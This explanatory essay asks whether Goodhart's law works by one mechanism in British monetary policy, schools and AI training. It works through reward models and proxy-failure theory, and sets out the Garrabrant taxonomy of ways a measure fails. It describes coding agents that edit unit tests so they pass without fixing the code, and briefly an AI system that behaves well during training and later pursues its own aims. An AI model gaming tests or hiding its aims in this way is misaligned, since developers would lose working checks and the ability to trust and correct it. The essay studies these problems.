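# Goodhart's law in institutions and machine learning: one mechanism or several?

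## Goodhart's law and the question it raises

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 while advising the Bank of England on monetary policy. Social scientists have since applied it to exam results and hospital waiting times, and AI researchers now apply it to the scores they use to train models. They disagree about whether these are all cases of the same process.

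Two cases show how wide the range is. In the early 1970s the Bank of England wanted to restrain spending and inflation. Its economists had found that the amount of money people held, the money stock, moved fairly predictably with incomes, prices and interest rates, so the Bank watched it as a guide to all three. Within about two years the money stock was growing much faster than the economists' equations predicted.

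In the other case, which is recent, a developer wants an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair faulty software. Checking every repair by hand takes too long, so the developer runs unit tests, small programs that each check whether one piece of code gives the right answer, and rewards the model when they pass. The model can earn the reward by repairing the software or by editing the tests so that they pass regardless. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists test rewriting among the typical ways coding agents score well without doing the task.

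Fixed terms make the cases easier to compare. The *goal* is what the person or institution setting the measure wants. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The *regulator* is whatever rewards or selects others by the proxy, and the *agent* is whatever it rewards or selects. An agent need not have intentions. *Optimization pressure* is the strength of the push toward high values of the proxy, or toward low values if the regulator wants the number kept down. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimizing the proxy weakens its link to the goal.

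| Term | British monetary policy | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Restrained spending and inflation | Software that works |
| Proxy | Growth of the money stock | Tests passed |
| Regulator | Bank of England and Treasury | The training process |
| Agent | Banks and their customers | The model |
| Source of optimization pressure | Interest rates; later, limits on deposits | Repeated adjustment of the model toward higher scores |

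### How training by reward works

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers first set these by training the network to predict text, then train it further by reward. In this second stage, the model produces an answer to a task, a person or program scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. The algorithm reinforces whatever raised the score, including behavior the developer never thought of.

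In coding and mathematics, a program can compute the score by running tests or checking answers. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a program that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning attached.

Most work has no such checker. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the choices. This is the *reward model*, and it then scores answers in place of the human judges. In the standard version it gives each answer a number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

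1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. The main model then trains to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where the *KL divergence* measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. With a low β the model can travel further in pursuit of reward.

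Strong optimization causes trouble because it pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. The scores for those answers depend more on surface features that people happened to like, such as length or an authoritative tone. *Reward hacking* is when a learning system gets high reward in ways its designers did not intend, and it covers both the padded answer and the rewritten test.

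### What broke in Britain, and when

The regularity behind Goodhart's remark was a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money households and firms will hold given their incomes, the price level and interest rates. Narrow money, or M1, is roughly cash and current accounts, and broad money, or M3, also includes deposits that pay interest. In 1970 Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, a colleague at the Bank, estimated functions for both and found them quite stable, as Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career.

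The authorities had kept direct controls on lending by the main banks more or less continuously since 1939, and the Bank thought these controls were inefficient and increasingly easy to evade. If the function was stable, a rise in interest rates would slow the growth of money by a predictable amount, making direct controls unnecessary. The Bank used Goodhart's work as one argument for a reform, Competition and Credit Control, which took effect in September 1971. The reform ended the ceilings on lending and the large banks' agreements with one another on interest rates.

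Then the equation for broad money (M3) failed. Graham Hacche measured the failure in a 1974 Bank research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. He fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict each of the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten. The prediction was off by more than twice the equation's standard error in eight quarters, though a sound equation should miss by that much only about one time in twenty. The M1 equation missed by that much in two quarters. The largest errors were for companies' holdings of M3, where the prediction for the third quarter of 1973 was off by more than 11%.

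The aggregate was therefore M3, although accounts differ. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, names M0, the narrowest measure, while complaining that the popular wording of the law distorts what Goodhart wrote. Goodhart's own recollection and Hacche's figures both point to M3, as does Hotson (2010) in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*. Hotson, who worked on monetary policy at the Bank as a junior economist, records that Britain chose broad money for its first published targets, while the Swiss and Canadians targeted narrow money.

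Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform. Banks could now compete for large deposits, so they offered much higher interest on them. At times these rates rose so far relative to lending rates that a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Each such loan added to M3 without anyone buying anything. Hacche reached a similar view, and found that companies' behaviour seemed easier to explain once he included the interest rate on certificates of deposit, the tradable receipts that banks were issuing for large sums.

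Later work suggests that "collapse" is too strong a word. Mark Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, estimated a demand function for sterling broad money from 1964 to 1985 that shows no break at the 1971 reform and forecasts the last twenty quarters well. His main innovation was including the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. On this reading, people still held more money when it paid more interest, as they always had, but the older equations had left out a variable that the reform made important.

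M3 also kept some connection with the goal. It surged in 1972 and 1973, before inflation surged, and it fell before inflation fell. Most British monetarists, economists who held that the growth of money drives inflation, took this as confirmation that broad money was the right thing to watch. Goodhart concedes that policy in those years was far too weak. But the equation clearly failed, and the Bank needed it to know how far to raise interest rates.

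During the boom the Bank did not reward or punish any bank for its contribution to M3, so the terms "regulator" and "agent" fit this period only loosely. That changed at the end of 1973, when the Prime Minister wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates and the Bank introduced the "corset", a limit on the growth of each bank's interest-bearing deposits. It worked well at first. When the authorities brought it back in 1976, the banks were better prepared, and credit bypassed the limit through the "bill leak". A bank guaranteed a company's short-term debt and an outside investor held it, so the company got its money but neither a loan nor a deposit appeared on the bank's books. This was *gaming*, deliberately improving the proxy by means that do not serve the goal, and it is the part of the episode most like rewriting the tests.

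Goodhart coined the law in 1975, between the two corsets, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. The paper he gave there, which he reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), was about the troubles since the 1971 reform. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In his memoir he quotes a blunter version, in which a regularity that a government seeks to rely on "will collapse". He meant the law as a joke and has called it a jocular footnote.

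A pattern across countries prompted the joke. Money equations performed poorly in most rich economies between 1972 and 1974, but Goodhart noticed that the equation for the central bank's preferred indicator almost always failed worst. This is better evidence for the law than the British case alone, because oil prices and inflation disturbed every aggregate and cannot easily explain why the chosen one suffered most. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports a similar result from a later comparison of developed economies by the economist Andersen, who found that in each country the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the others. Reverse causation remains possible, since central banks may have favoured the kinds of money that financial change was about to disturb.

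Formal targets came afterwards. In July 1976 the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced a target for M3 of about 12% growth over the year, and in December he moved to sterling M3, which excludes deposits in foreign currency. He later wrote that the Bank and Treasury had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973. The Conservative government made sterling M3 the centre of a multi-year plan in April 1980, and three months later it cut interest rates while sterling M3 was growing faster than its target. Further deregulation in the early 1980s disrupted the Bank's rebuilt equations as well, and the government stopped publishing monetary targets in 1987. By then sterling M3 was the stock illustration of Goodhart's law, and The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) had called it the "prime example".

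Britain's broad-money equation failed in 1972 and 1973, before the published target of 1976. This reverses the usual story, in which a reliable relationship broke because governments made it a target. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) tell that story in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, and Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2015), comes close to doing so. Hotson even argues that the targets never rested on an econometric equation. In his account, they were meant to discipline government spending, and an internal Bank note of 1977 had already concluded that no simple equation for M3 existed. The failure did follow a decision to rely on the equation instead of direct controls, which fits Goodhart's phrase "for control purposes" quite well but the word "target" badly.

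### Campbell, Lucas and Strathern

At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim. He wrote in 1976 that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was the achievement test, which may show quite well what pupils know until raising the scores becomes the aim of teaching. Goodhart's sentence covers only the loss of information. Campbell added that the activity itself suffers, so that pupils get a worse education as well as a less informative mark, and that the harm grows as the indicator is used more. A coding agent that rewrites tests also does the kind of harm Campbell described, because the developer loses a working set of tests as well as an accurate score.

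In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why statistical relationships can fail when policy changes. Economists then estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that such equations describe how people behaved under the old policy. People plan around the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour and with it the numbers in the equation. The Lucas critique doesn't require a target or a measure, since it applies even to a change in tax rules. It also implies a remedy that the other formulations lack, which is to model people's decisions instead of the correlations those decisions produced.

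Goodhart grants that his law contains the core of Lucas's argument, and says he based it on limited observation without deeper analysis. But he says it also covers something Lucas left out, which is how a target can affect the authorities that set it. They want to be able to show that they met the target, so they may change their own conduct, or ignore it when the banks or firms they supervise manipulate the figure.

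The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was describing a relation between several quantities, and he wrote only that it would *tend* to collapse. Strathern's wording refers to a single measure and omits "tend". It also doesn't mention a government or a cause, and it applies to anything people count and aim at.

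Because of that breadth, it spread to computer science. Thomas and Uminsky quote it and observe that training a neural network means adjusting parameters to improve a number, so in machine learning the measure is the target by definition. They infer that AI increases the risks of optimizing metrics. This inference holds if "target" means the same thing for a university department as for a training algorithm. Lucas's cause, at least, does not automatically apply to both, because it depends on people anticipating a policy and responding to it. A model's parameters can shift toward rewriting tests merely because earlier edits of that sort scored well.

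The five terms that describe both the British banks and the coding agent are general enough to fit many other things, and one widely used taxonomy lists four separate ways for a proxy to diverge from a goal. Whether the two cases share a mechanism matters because the two fields hold different kinds of evidence. Institutions offer decades of experience with real stakes but very few controlled experiments. Machine learning researchers can raise the optimization pressure step by step, hold everything else fixed and run the trial again. If the two cases share a mechanism, evidence about one bears on the other, and the way banks, schools and hospitals have responded to targets partly shows how to expect AI systems to respond to rewards, but it may not if the cases only look alike.

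## The claim that one mechanism explains every case

Two cases can be "the same" in at least three ways. They may have only a *surface resemblance*, meaning they look alike or attract the same words. For example, people say that a teacher drilling pupils on past papers and a model rewriting its tests are both "gaming the metric". They may have a *shared formal structure*, meaning the same relations hold between their parts, whether or not the parts are alike. Psychologists call this analogy (Gentner, 2025, *Analogy*). Or they may have a *shared causal mechanism*, meaning the same kind of process produces the result in both.

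Gravity and light show why we need to distinguish structure from mechanism. The pull between two bodies is GMm/r² and the intensity of a lamp's light is P/4πr², where r is the distance, M and m are the masses, G is a constant and P is the lamp's power. Doubling the distance reduces each to a quarter, because both influences spread evenly over a sphere whose area grows with r². Someone who knew only the law for light could correctly predict how gravity weakens with distance, but would get most other predictions about gravity wrong. A sheet of cardboard blocks light but has no effect on the pull. Two identical, equally distant stars on opposite sides of a planet give it twice the light of one star, but their pulls cancel.

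A surface resemblance between two cases is a reason to investigate, but little more. *The Material Theory of Induction* notes a long-standing complaint that "bare analogy" authorizes too many inferences, because almost any two things are alike in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, though it adds that the two are hard to separate fully. A shared structure can justify only the conclusions that follow from the structure itself, and only once someone has checked that both cases meet its assumptions. A shared mechanism also lets us predict which remedies will work and what will make the effect stop.

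A shared mechanism can be quite abstract. Finches and bacteria both adapt by natural selection, although their bodies have little in common. Biologists can call this one mechanism because the same intervention, removing inherited variation, stops adaptation in both. That is a fair standard for a theory of Goodhart effects, which also has to cover systems as different as banks and neural networks.

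### The proposal

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) makes the fullest case for a single explanation. Its four authors, who come from neuroscience, economics and ecology, list two dozen examples, from exam scores and the Vietnam War's body counts to addiction and mate choice. They call the divergence of proxy and goal in all of these *proxy failure*. They accept that the physical processes differ from case to case, but argue that the recurring features reveal "a single core phenomenon".

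Their account uses the same four roles that describe the British banks and the coding agent: regulator, goal, agent and proxy. Neither regulators nor agents need minds, and a regulator's goal may be only apparent. Peahens, for example, are regulators, peacocks are agents, and the tail is a proxy for the quality of offspring. In addiction, the regulator is a brain circuit that ranks actions, the agents are the competing neural representations of those actions, and dopamine signals are the proxy for value. The only firm requirement for agents is that they have more than one way to produce the proxy.

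The core of the theory is three propositions:

- **A.** A regulator with a goal will usually pursue it through one or more proxies.
- **B.** Feedback based on the proxy creates a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart.
- **C.** They do come apart unless something in the system counteracts the pressure.

Proposition A follows from three limits on regulators. They usually cannot observe the goal directly, they cannot foresee every consequence of an agent's actions, and they have to rank options consistently, which in practice means giving each option a single score.

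The pressure in proposition B arises only if the system meets two conditions. The feedback must have consequences for the agents, and higher stakes make the pressure stronger. The system must also be complex enough that the causes of the proxy and the causes of the goal overlap only partly. A diagram in the article sorts these causes into three groups, labelled c1, c2 and c3. One of the article's examples is of marsupials, where some mothers bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race to claim one. In 1920 a biologist reported 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats.

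| | Coding agent | School | Newborn marsupial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Software that works | Educated pupils | Healthy offspring |
| Proxy | Tests passed | Exam scores | Speed in reaching a teat |
| c1: causes of the goal only | Handling cases that no test covers | Teaching what the exam leaves out | Growth of organs the race does not use |
| c2: causes of both | Repairing the fault | Teaching the examined subject well | General vigor |
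| c3: causes of the proxy only | Rewriting the tests | Drilling question formats | Oversized forearms |

The regulator rewards the proxy in the hope of strengthening c2. But c3 is often the easiest way to raise the proxy, so effort shifts toward c3, sometimes at the expense of c1. Even if agents don't look for easy ways to raise the proxy, these will eventually emerge if the agents' actions or traits vary at random and the regulator keeps selecting on the proxy. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to contain more of these easy ways, though they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. They also fit a well-known taxonomy of four kinds of Goodhart effect into the same scheme.

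Pressure doesn't always produce failure. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake them, and biologists call these index signals. Others inflate but stay informative. A regulator may tolerate some noise, or the whole scheme may collapse, as a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi did. The constraint the article discusses most is selection among the regulators themselves. A company whose internal targets reward the wrong things loses money, so its managers correct the targets or it eventually goes bankrupt. Where regulators face few such constraints, as in some human institutions, John and colleagues expect failure to be persistent and far-reaching.

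### Three objections and the replies

The journal published twenty commentaries on the article. The same four authors replied in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), concluding that the commentaries had confirmed the article's main proposition, that the cases reflect one core phenomenon. Many commentators did supply new examples. But examples chosen because they fit a pattern cannot show that one process produces it, and three commentators gave reasons to doubt that one does.

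Nonacs argued that two of the ecological examples are not failures. John and colleagues suggest that peahens can get locked into preferring long tails that no longer indicate health. Nonacs answered that a peahen's goal, in evolutionary terms, is to have more grandchildren than her rivals. If other peahens like long tails, a long-tailed son will mate more often, so the tail predicts what she needs. Nonacs made a similar argument about the marsupials. A newborn that won the race but died before breeding would leave no descendants, so selection should settle on the forearms that best balance winning the race against surviving afterwards, which also suits the mother.

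John and colleagues call this view of the peahen "completely valid" but still ask whether the tail indicates any underlying quality or is valuable only because others value it. They imagine a second island where predators catch the peacocks with the longest tails, so the birds waste less energy on display and are fitter on average. Newborn marsupials, too, would all save energy if they could somehow agree to halve the size of their paws, because only their relative speed matters. This is a good argument that the competition is wasteful for the population, but it doesn't answer Nonacs, who judged the tail by what it does for one peahen. John and colleagues also concede that biologists rightly dispute whether the good of a population counts as a goal.

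Pernu argued more generally that whether an outcome is a failure depends on whose desired outcome we compare it with, and therefore on the level at which we describe the system. An addictive drug wrecks a person's long-term plans, but at the level of the dopamine system everything is working as it should. Pernu proposed replacing talk of agents and goals with control theory, the engineering study of how one system steers another by feedback, and judging the result at the level of the larger system that contains both.

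The authors reply that a controller's target state is a goal, which seems right. They also deny that the larger system's standpoint is always the correct one. The market for an addictive product is larger than any of its customers, yet they would put the customers' goals first. Most people would probably agree, but this is a moral judgment about whose goals should count, and facts about how the proxy works cannot settle it.

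Bartlett's complaint bears most directly on mechanism. Bartlett argued that selection only eliminates, so it can remove a bad proxy or preserve a good one, but something else has to create proxies. The article also treats two quite different processes as one because both are called "selection". A person can choose an action for its later effects, but natural selection cannot favor a trait for a benefit that has yet to arrive.

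The British banks differ from a training algorithm in the same way, because the banks could prepare for the corset's return, while the algorithm reinforces only what has already scored well.

John and colleagues answered that they never meant to equate the two processes, only to point out a "functional equivalence" between them. They added that selection is a hard constraint in either case, because a firm that stays unprofitable for too long fails. The first part of this answer concedes a lot, because functional equivalence describes a structure in which both processes do the same job, which is to increase whatever raises the proxy. Two processes can do the same job and still react differently to an intervention. For example, announcing that inspections will start next year may change what a bank does today, but it cannot change which mutations spread.

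### Who chooses the goal?

John and colleagues answer disputes like these by arguing that proxy failure is always relative to an assigned regulator, goal and agent, and that no single assignment is correct. This explains why they and Nonacs can agree on every fact about peacocks and still disagree about whether anything has failed. It also makes their thesis worryingly easy to satisfy. They grant that one can always describe a system by a goal under which nothing has failed, and it seems about as easy to find a goal under which something has.

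John and colleagues classify the same use of psychological tests differently depending on which goal they assign to the psychologists. Higgins and colleagues, in another of the commentaries, had observed that psychologists often use test scores without enough evidence that the scores measure the intended trait. In response, John and colleagues distinguish *open* failure, where a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimizing it, from *closed* failure, where optimizing it has made it worse. Only closed failure meets their original definition. If the psychologists' goal is to understand the trait, they class the test scores as an open failure. If the goal is to communicate valid measures in journals, they class the scores as a closed failure, because competition for publication favors simple numbers over careful ones.

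Proposition C adds to the problem, because any divergence between proxy and goal can be attributed to the pressure, and any lack of divergence to some constraint on it. Unless someone names the constraint in advance, no observation could count against the theory.

A theorist can also make the opposite error of ruling out proxy failure by assumption. John and colleagues raise this objection to the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued that because addicts take drugs, their drug use by definition reflects their preferences. The objection is sound, but a theorist who picks the goal after seeing the outcome can just as easily guarantee a finding of failure.

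Even so, the thesis can exclude cases. John and colleagues rejected one proposed example, the rarity of reliable signs of paternity in animals, because the proxy is missing rather than failing. They were unsure about two others, medical rules of thumb and spoken requests, because neither comes down to a single number. The distinction between open and closed failure also leads to a testable prediction that relying more heavily on the proxy may help if the failure is open but will tend to make things worse if it is closed.

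The theory needs a way to specify the goal before looking at the result. Bartlett offered a criterion from the philosophy of biology, under which a process has a goal if reaching it uses the system's energy and helps to keep the system going. The authors don't address this criterion in their reply, and it would be hard to apply to a ministry. The problem is milder for software, because the developer wants a program that works and can write that down before training starts.

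Institutions are a harder case because a figure that has stopped tracking the official goal may still serve another one quite well. If Hotson is right that Britain's published monetary targets were meant to discipline government spending, the breakdown of the M3 equation was not in itself a failure of the targets. Goodhart observed that authorities also want to be able to show that they met a target. Fernández-Dols went further and argued that institutions can survive for centuries on an "illusion of accomplishment", because no measure could capture goals as abstract as justice or safety. John and colleagues think blaming the goals goes too far, but they agree that a proxy can serve mainly to make those in power look legitimate.

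### Shared structure, with the mechanism left open

A mathematical model would help settle what the cases share, because building one would require stating the common process exactly. John and colleagues admit that they don't have one. While writing, they realized that formal models of proxy failure tend to be highly specific to one domain, and that it is unclear how these models relate to each other or what a model of the unified mechanism would look like.

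More general models now exist. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) represents the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and presents its results as relevant wherever a metric stands in for a more complex goal, including in education and public policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalization that does not depend on how a system learns. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth borrows the term "proxy failure" for a model in which resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the features that matter. In this model, an optimizer that settles at the proxy's maximum drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level. The result holds for a university department that counts publications as well as for an AI system.

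These models are general because they leave out the process of optimization. Neth makes no assumption about the path the optimizer takes to the maximum, and lists uncertainty and strategic interaction among the model's omissions. A result like this applies both to bankers who plan ahead and to networks that training adjusts step by step, because it does not depend on how either reaches the maximum. It plays the same role here as the sphere does in the case of gravity and light.

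A shared structure can still be informative. Princeton University once tried to halt grade inflation on its own. According to John and colleagues, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. A peahen that preferred short tails would have a similar problem, because her short-tailed sons would be unattractive to other peahens. In both cases, a regulator that abandons an inflated proxy alone is penalized as long as the others keep using it. Someone who understood the peahen case could have predicted Princeton's problem, even though one penalty works through inheritance and the other through reputation.

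John and colleagues establish a shared structure of this kind, stated in words and a diagram, which goes well beyond surface resemblance but falls short of a shared mechanism. An investigator can use their two conditions to decide what to check in a new case. The conditions also have some causal content, since they imply that removing the feedback or closing off the c3 routes should relieve the pressure. But the diagram shows the crucial step, in which rewarding a proxy changes what the agents do, as a grey arrow that, according to the caption, stands for indirect mechanisms "such as incentivization or selection". Biologists can explain the corresponding step in the same way for finches and bacteria, whereas here the arrow stands for a banker's plan in one case and an adjustment of parameters in another.

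The gap is widest for AI. The article covers neuroscience, economics and ecology in detail, but learning systems get only four rows of a table, a few paragraphs and a remark that a full analysis is beyond its scope. Two of those rows list "potential strategies" and "potential outcomes" as the agents, so a possible course of action has the role that a bank or a teacher has elsewhere. John and colleagues defend this by treating behavior as a selection among actions, the step that Bartlett disputed.

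So the experience of schools and banks gives a developer good reason to check for easy ways to raise a score without advancing the goal, and to expect strong feedback to favor them. How quickly that happens, and which safeguards prevent it, depends on the process, which the grey arrow does not specify.

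## Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

John and colleagues leave open how rewarding a proxy makes it diverge from the goal. In the slightly older *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) wrote that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon" and proposed at least four mechanisms for this divergence, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each mechanism a simple model and split three of them into subtypes.

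Garrabrant illustrated all four with height and basketball. A coach who picks players by height alone will get fairly good ones, but not as good as their height suggests (regressional). The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller won't succeed, because playing doesn't cause height (causal). Players who know the coach picks by height may lie about theirs (adversarial).

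In the simplest setting, a regulator can see the proxy M but not the goal G, and accepts every option whose M reaches some cutoff. Raising the cutoff increases the optimization pressure. This setting is enough to produce the regressional and extremal types.

### Regressional: selecting for luck

Suppose a university admits applicants by an exam. The goal G is ability, and the score M is ability plus luck on the day:

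M = G + noise.

Let ability and luck be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An applicant scores 4. People with very high scores tend to be both able and lucky, so the university should expect an ability below 4. Gao and colleagues give the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022):

expected G = mean of G + (M − mean of G − mean of noise) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

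where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here both means are 0 and both variances are 1, so the expected ability is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The other two points are luck.

An applicant who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3. The shortfall has grown from 2 to 3, but the university still does better by preferring the higher score. This depends on the noise having thin tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that the goal can fall when the discrepancy between proxy and goal is long-tailed.

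The same thing happens when a developer trains a hundred versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a short test. Part of the winner's lead comes from which questions happened to be on the test, so that version will probably do worse on a new test. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects and write that it "cannot be avoided". But Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say it seems the easiest to beat. Their method is Bayesian correction, which combines the score with what the regulator already knows about the whole population, as the formula above does.

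Both remarks can be true because one is about the choice and the other is about the forecast. A university that expects an ability of 2 from an applicant who scores 4 will be right on average, so correcting the forecast removes the disappointment. But it doesn't find a better applicant, because in this example the correction halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The top scorer still got there partly by luck. Only more information, such as a second exam, would improve the choice.

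Occasionally the correction does improve the choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the goal follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. An option whose proxy is 9 has a goal value of either −1 or 19, and one whose proxy is −8 has a goal value of either 2 or −18. Values like 19 and −18 almost never occur in that distribution, so the goal values are almost certainly −1 and 2, and the option with the lower proxy is better.

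Demski and Garrabrant note that calculating the correction exactly is often infeasible, and that the result can be trusted only if the regulator's assumptions allow for the way the world is. Manheim takes a similar position in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. He accepts that the effect is unavoidable under unconstrained optimization but thinks people should be able to avoid the resulting mistakes.

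### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for the proxy leads to unusual cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions.

In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned only a rough approximation of it. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − M²/20, and the regulator has only seen values of M between 0 and 2. In that range, "G equals M" is never off by more than 0.2, so it looks like a good rule. But G peaks at 5 when M is 10 and falls back to 0 when M is 20. Manheim and Garrabrant say this often happens in machine learning, when someone fits too simple a curve because the higher-order terms are small in the data. Similarly, if longer answers were usually better among the ones people compared, a reward model may give high scores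 to answers far longer than anyone wants to read.

In a *change of regime*, the regulator may have learned the correct relationship for the observed range, but a different one applies beyond it. Their simple model is G = M + x up to some boundary a, and G = M + y above it. If x is 0, y is −8 and a is 10, the goal G drops from 10 to about 2 as the proxy M crosses the boundary, and doesn't return to 10 until the proxy reaches 18. Better measurement below the boundary would not reveal this drop, whereas in the first version it could at least reveal the curve.

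A change of regime might look like this in an institution. A health ministry finds that hospitals with shorter stays tend to give better care, so it sends more patients to the hospitals with the shortest stays. Some of these are small hospitals without intensive care, where stays are short because the sickest patients have to be transferred elsewhere. That process differs from the one behind the original correlation, although no hospital has gamed the measure.

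A limit on which options are possible can also produce the effect. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a proxy and a goal that follow a correlated normal distribution, except that no point can lie outside a circle around the center. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is 5. Options with a proxy of 3 have an expected goal of about 2.4, but the highest possible proxy, 5, occurs only at the point where the goal is 0. Someone who picks the option with the highest proxy from a small sample does well on both measures, but with an enormous sample they end up near that point.

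The problem may not show under weak optimization. Wang and colleagues observe that high reward goes along with real quality early in training. One remedy is to limit how hard the regulator optimizes. Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, in which a system draws at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a set of options it has reason to trust. If the average error across the whole set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because at worst all the error falls on the options in that fraction. With c = 0.1, choosing from the top tenth limits the expected overestimate to 1, and choosing from the top hundredth limits it to 10. The method doesn't provide the trusted set, and lowering f may appear to improve performance until the method fails.

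### Causal: changing the relationship by acting on it

Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene. A ministry that picks schools with high scores is selecting, while one that acts to raise scores is intervening, which can change what the scores mean. This can happen even if the regulator hasn't misunderstood anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an engineer who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

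They distinguish three kinds of intervention, according to where the regulator acts.

*Shared-cause intervention* changes something that affects both the proxy and the goal. Suppose a pupil's exam score and knowledge each equal study skills plus a separate noise term, where skills and both noise terms are independent and standard normal. Score and knowledge then have a correlation of 0.5 across pupils. If a school trains every pupil to the same high level of study skills, say 3, average score and average knowledge both rise from 0 to 3, so the policy has worked. But the correlation falls to zero because pupils now differ only by noise, so the exam can no longer rank them by knowledge.

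*Intermediary intervention* acts on a link in the chain from the goal to the proxy. Pupils who enjoy reading borrow more books, so the library records more loans. If a school makes every pupil borrow five books a week, loans go up but no longer indicate how much anyone enjoys reading.

In *metric manipulation*, someone changes the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Nothing else changes, so the grades become less useful or useless as a measure of learning.

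A mistaken belief about causes produces causal Goodhart only if the regulator acts on it by trying to raise the proxy. If a ministry wrongly believes that high scores cause good teaching but only uses the scores to choose schools, Manheim and Garrabrant class any resulting trouble as regressional or extremal. Garrabrant had already proposed a practical test in 2017, which is to check whether the problem disappears when the regulator picks cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it.

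At that time Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example. Ashton (2020) constructed one in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, where a standard learning algorithm acts on something that correlates with its objective but does not reliably cause it. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different strategy chose, made this error, while an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the results of its current strategy, did not. We would expect this difference from the theory, since the on-policy algorithm gets its data from its own interventions, but one simple example can't show how common the error is.

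### Adversarial: someone else acts on the proxy

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Its cases divide mainly by whether the regulator has rewarded that agent.

In *adversarial misalignment* it has not. The agent knows which proxy the regulator will use and arranges things so that the regulator's own choice serves the agent. Imagine a ministry that expands the schools with the best exam averages, which depend partly on teaching and partly on parents' income. A publisher that wants its textbooks in more classrooms gives free copies to schools in rich districts. The books do nothing for results, but when the ministry expands the top schools it also spreads the books. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

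- regulator's proxy = regulator's goal + X
- agent's proxy = agent's goal × X

where X is parents' income in the example. The publisher makes its books common where X is high, and the ministry then selects for high X without meaning to.

They link this case to Campbell's law, which is slightly awkward because teachers who drill pupils for a test often have a reward at stake. The machine learning example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is an AI system with aims its developers don't share. It behaves well while it lacks the power to do otherwise, so it passes training and testing and later pursues its own aims.

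In a *cobra effect* the regulator does offer a reward, so the agent wants a high proxy in addition to whatever it wanted before. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. John and colleagues describe a better-documented case from Hanoi. In 1902, French officials there feared bubonic plague and promised one cent for every rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, perhaps because people had let them live to breed, and some residents started rat farms. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

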